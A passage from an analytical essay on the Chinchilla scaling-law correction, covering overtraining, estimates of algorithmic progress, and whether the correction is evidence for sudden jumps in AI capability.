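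Erdil's last reason is that developers can use models to write synthetic training text, which puts more compute into each training token without adding parameters. He also gave about 80% odds that most of the next generation of leading models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Kimi K3, an open model, now has more total parameters than GPT-4 reportedly has.

### How far overtraining can go

Each further rise in the ratio lowers the loss by less. By the corrected formula, doubling the training text of either Llama 3-8B or Llama 3-70B would lower its predicted loss by about 0.007. The gain is the same for both because it depends only on how much text a model has already seen. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that moving away from the best split between parameters and tokens in either direction can reduce effective compute by orders of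 magnitude, but reductions that large occur only very far from the optimum. With the corrected constants, even 1,875 tokens per parameter reduces effective compute by a factor of 5.5, and the factor exceeds ten only at ratios of several thousand.

Overtrained models may also be harder to fine-tune. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues that found this, and their own results are consistent with it. The best ratio in their experiments was somewhat lower after fine-tuning, though still far above 20. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the best overtrained model solved 66.8% after one form of fine-tuning, compared with 57.6% for the best ordinary model, so the disadvantage did not cancel the benefit of extra attempts. Kricheli and colleagues list another 2025 study, which reports that beyond some point, more text harms a model trained at low numerical precision.

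A developer also has to guess demand before training starts. Sardana and colleagues assume that developers can predict it and that models of equal quality attract equal use. The extra training compute is wasted if the product fails. But a smaller model may attract more users than an equally good larger one because it answers faster, which would strengthen the case for the smaller size.

The supply of training text may be the tightest limit for large models. Sardana's analysis assumes that developers have as much text as they need, but those who run short can repeat it. *TinyLlama* (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens for up to three passes, or about 2,700 tokens per parameter, of which about 900 are distinct. Muennighoff and colleagues found up to four passes nearly harmless, which leaves little room for repetition beyond *TinyLlama*'s three.

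A high ratio is much easier to reach with a small model. Llama 3-8B reached a ratio of 1,875 with 15 trillion tokens. At the same ratio, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model would have needed about 760 trillion tokens, 23 times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

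## Does the episode count for or against sudden jumps in capability?

People who forecast AI progress disagree about whether better methods come mostly from a few large insights or from thousands of small improvements. They also disagree about whether a large insight makes capability jump when it arrives or raises it gradually. The Chinchilla correction is a useful test case because it was a single idea, published on a known date, with a gain that researchers can estimate.

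Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes an older version of this dispute. One side holds that people working on a machine-learning task soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Byrnes loosely associates this view with Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could plausibly approach the state of the art within three years. The other side expects there to be a very large number of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

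Byrnes expects a sudden transition partly because he holds the view he associates with Christiano. He argues that if a new kind of AI replaced language models, its developers would soon make it about as efficient as it could be. He thinks the history of language models supports his side, but he does not consider the analogy strong evidence.

### A history with two large steps

Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence that progress was concentrated. They reconstructed the gains in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023, starting from the LSTM, the network design that came before the transformer. In the current revision of their paper, 2023 methods are 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM at a training compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

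Efficiency gains multiply, so the natural way to divide the total is to count doublings. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published factors.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Improvements with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
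| All together | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total gain in training efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress came in bursts, with rare design changes separated by long periods of small refinements.

The correction's share is less certain than the table suggests. Gundlach's team extrapolated the gap between LSTMs and transformers from experiments that divided compute well for both, then used the Chinchilla loss formula to calculate how much a transformer would lose under the Kaplan rule. The factor of 3.7 is therefore the part of the transformer's gain that the team counted separately, and a different estimate would leave the total unchanged. With the corrected constants in the loss formula, the correction is a factor of 2.4 and its share falls to 11%. A factor of two, the best single figure for Gopher, would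 make the share 9%.

The method also implies that the total would still be 3,360 if nobody had ever followed the Kaplan rule. The transformer gave developers something new, whereas the Chinchilla rule recovered efficiency they had lost by following a mistaken rule. Byrnes similarly thinks developers have always kept their transformers' settings close to the best values, with this one exception.

To measure the small improvements, Gundlach's team took a modern transformer and reversed one change at a time. A newer activation function (the step that transforms signals inside each layer) improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position improved it by a factor of 1.44. Different learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%. Multiplying the separate results for four such changes predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but reversing all four together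 showed a gain of only 1.33. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore overstate their combined effect.

### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

These results come from very small experiments. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. The loss above its floor fell as C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and as C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. The team extrapolated these two trends to compute budgets about 100,000 times larger.

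Over such a distance, a small error in either exponent causes a very large error in the estimated gain. When the team changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction but held the losses at 10^16 FLOP to their measured values, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When it changed the exponent without holding those losses fixed, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain in every case. If the correction stays at 3.7, its share is between 12% and 21% over the narrower range.

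The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

Earlier versions of the study included projections for later years and gave different numbers. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where most of the team works, reported that the same two changes made up 91% of the gain at the 2025 compute frontier, estimated at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Forethought quotes a total gain of 21,400-fold from one of these versions. If the correction were worth 9.4-fold at that budget, it would account for about 22% of the total. This share is larger than in the current revision mainly because the advantage over the Kaplan rule grows with compute, and the budget here is larger.

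The list of small improvements is also incomplete. One commenter on Byrnes's post named 15 techniques that the study had not tested, all used in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and credited one of them, a new optimiser, with a roughly twofold gain. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023. Byrnes then raised his estimate to allow for up to a tenfold gain since 2018 from changes to the learning algorithm, not counting the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. If he is right, small improvements matter more than the table suggests, though they still add only about 30% a year.

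### A smooth trend over the same period

The best-known evidence for steady progress comes from Ho and colleagues. Using published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Over nine years, that amounts to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

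They adapted the Chinchilla loss formula so that each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year:

L = A/(N × e^(gY))^α + B/(D × e^(hY))^β.

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement for parameters (N) and data (D). Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the halving time is ln 2/(g + h). The preferred fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

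The formula assumes smooth growth, so its smooth result is not evidence that growth was smooth. But Ho and colleagues also checked whether the rate changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each of these dates. The difference was very pronounced for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and usually slight for the others. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up overall, but warned that their data could not rule out smaller changes. All of the dates were too early to test for an effect of Chinchilla.

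Even with a later date, the formula might not have captured the gain, because it takes the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D) as separate inputs. When a developer moves compute from parameters to text, N falls and D rises, and the formula predicts a lower loss without any change in g or h. It therefore attributes most of the benefit of a better split to the inputs rather than to better methods.

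The correction was also small compared with the noise in the data. A factor of two is one halving, or eight months of the trend, and the confidence interval for the halving time spans more than eight months. The models differed in their tokenizers, how much surrounding text they could use, and how researchers tested them. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues note that the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws are hard to tell apart in that range.

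The smooth trend is therefore weak evidence against a step in 2022, but it indicates how much such a step could matter. A factor of two is about 7% of the total 22,000-fold gain, measured in doublings. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer contributed a factor of 7.2, or about 20% of the total. Gundlach's team puts the transformer's share at more than three times that, so the two studies disagree much more about the transformer than about Chinchilla.

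The trend study's first author, Anson Ho, has since accepted part of the case against it. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he writes that much of the measured progress may come from running a few scale-dependent methods with more compute, rather than from a steady supply of new ones. He also concedes that his model wrongly assumed every laboratory had equally good methods. According to Parker Whitfill, a critic he cites, the true rate of progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower. But Ho also has doubts about Gundlach's reconstruction, mainly because it extrapolates so far.

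### Better text as a third explanation

Both accounts may give too much credit to algorithms. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling any improvement that extra compute does not explain "algorithmic progress", because much of that improvement comes from better training text. Ho agrees that better text probably played a large part.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the text from pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web collection. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text was worth a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe a factor of 3.7.

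This 3.7 is unrelated to the identical figure for the Chinchilla correction. Patel and Han searched for the best balance of parameters and tokens for every combination, even the 2019 recipe, so their results leave out the correction. Including it would have made little difference, because the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules recommend nearly the same model size at their scale of around 10^19 FLOP.

The experiment supports gradual progress in that text collections improved through better extraction, filtering and removal of duplicates, which looks more like accumulated engineering than one insight. But Patel and Han had only one collection for each year, so they could not tell how many separate improvements contributed to the gain. They also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

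They add that the main value of better recipes may have been to make large training runs possible. A method that keeps a long run stable might save no compute in a small experiment but still be necessary to train a large model. Neither their study nor Gundlach's measures that kind of progress.

### Did Chinchilla's exam scores jump?

Progress can be concentrated in a few ideas without causing sudden jumps in capability. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM has kept growing with compute, so a large part of the gain from that one idea arrived over several years. For Chinchilla, the best evidence of a jump is its score of 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions in March 2022. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

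But Gopher had already scored 60.0%, more than forecasters had expected for June 2022. They were therefore underestimating progress before DeepMind changed its ratio of text to parameters, and that error accounts for part of Chinchilla's lead over the forecast. Gopher was 3.4 points below the forecast for June 2023, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher. The new ratio alone would have been enough to pass that forecast if it produced a little under half of the gain. It may well have done so, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the new optimiser and the other changes.

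A gain of 7.6 points was also not unusual for the period. Gopher had beaten GPT-3 by 16 points without a better ratio of tokens to parameters. Google's PaLM, trained with more than four times Chinchilla's compute but the older, lower ratio of tokens to parameters, soon beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks.

The forecasts show that people were surprised, but a jump should also be large compared with the progress already under way. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that physical training compute doubled about every six months. If methods also doubled in efficiency every eight months, effective compute doubled about every three and a half months. The table converts three estimates of the correction into months of progress at those rates.

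| Gain from the correction | Basis | Months of better methods alone | Months of better methods and more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gopher, corrected constants | 8 | 3.4 |
| 3.7 | Gundlach's estimate for 2023 | 15 | 6.5 |
| 10 | Roughly Gundlach's estimate for 2025 | 27 | 11 |

These figures are rough because the eight-month trend is uncertain. If methods improve more slowly than that, the correction is larger relative to other improvements in methods. Growth in compute limits this effect in the last column, where a factor of two would equal only six months of progress even if methods did not otherwise improve.

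So the correction looks large compared with other improvements in method, but modest as a part of overall progress. It was also modest compared with the increases in effective compute that matter in forecasts of sudden change. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates how quickly AI might go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Its best guess is that this takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, with anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. On a log scale, a factor of two covers 7.5% of a 10,000-fold increase, and a factor of 3.7 covers 14%. If only a tenfold increase were needed, the same factors would cover 30% and 57%, and a correction of this size could matter a great deal.

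The report also assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort. It can represent an insight like Chinchilla as a rise in effective compute but cannot show whether larger, rarer insights are possible.

### A later or secret correction

The correction might have been small only because DeepMind found the mistake early. Forethought points out that an improvement whose benefit grows with scale can help more if researchers discover it later. In its example, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 today might cut it by a factor of 100 when a future developer first applies it at a much larger scale.

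The same calculation for Chinchilla assumes that developers had kept training every model on 300 billion tokens. Switching to the best split of compute between model size and data at a hundred times GPT-3's compute would then have made training 33 times as efficient, using the corrected constants. That gain equals about 17 months of progress at the combined pace in the table. A developer who found the mistake at that point could have made that gain in a single training run.

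A gain like this would be more dangerous to competitors if it were kept secret. DeepMind published its finding, and open developers caught up within about a year. Had it not published, it could have kept its advantage for as long as others trained on too little text, and the advantage would have grown as their budgets increased. There is little direct evidence of how often laboratories keep such gains secret. Ho says that some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, but he gives no example of a large correction that one of them kept to itself.

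The most direct argument against sudden jumps is that a mistake wasting a lot of compute is hard to overlook. In Forethought's example, even a badly built transformer, first tried in 2026, might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and researchers would notice either gain. The 33-fold gain from Chinchilla requires a developer to build a model with 17 trillion parameters without ever testing whether more text would help. With compute doubling every six months, budgets would have taken more than three years after GPT-3 to grow enough for a model that size.

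Byrnes says the correction took as long as it did partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large, after which researchers found it fairly soon. He also says that finding it required many expensive runs. The dates fit the first explanation, since GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and DeepMind published the correction less than two years later. Cost is a weaker explanation, because the later study that traced Kaplan's error used only about 1% of GPT-3's compute.

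This reply is incomplete, because an expensive error prompts people to look for it only if they have something better to compare with, and in 2021 nearly every large model had the same fault. BigScience measured its own scaling law before training BLOOM and still reproduced Kaplan's mistake. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a scale-dependent method can look unimpressive in small experiments, which are the ones most researchers can afford.

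A correction also requires an earlier mistake, and Byrnes knows of only one on this scale in the history of the transformer, which suggests that large mistakes are rare. But he can count only mistakes that have been published, so his count is weak evidence about those that remain undetected or that a laboratory has corrected in private.
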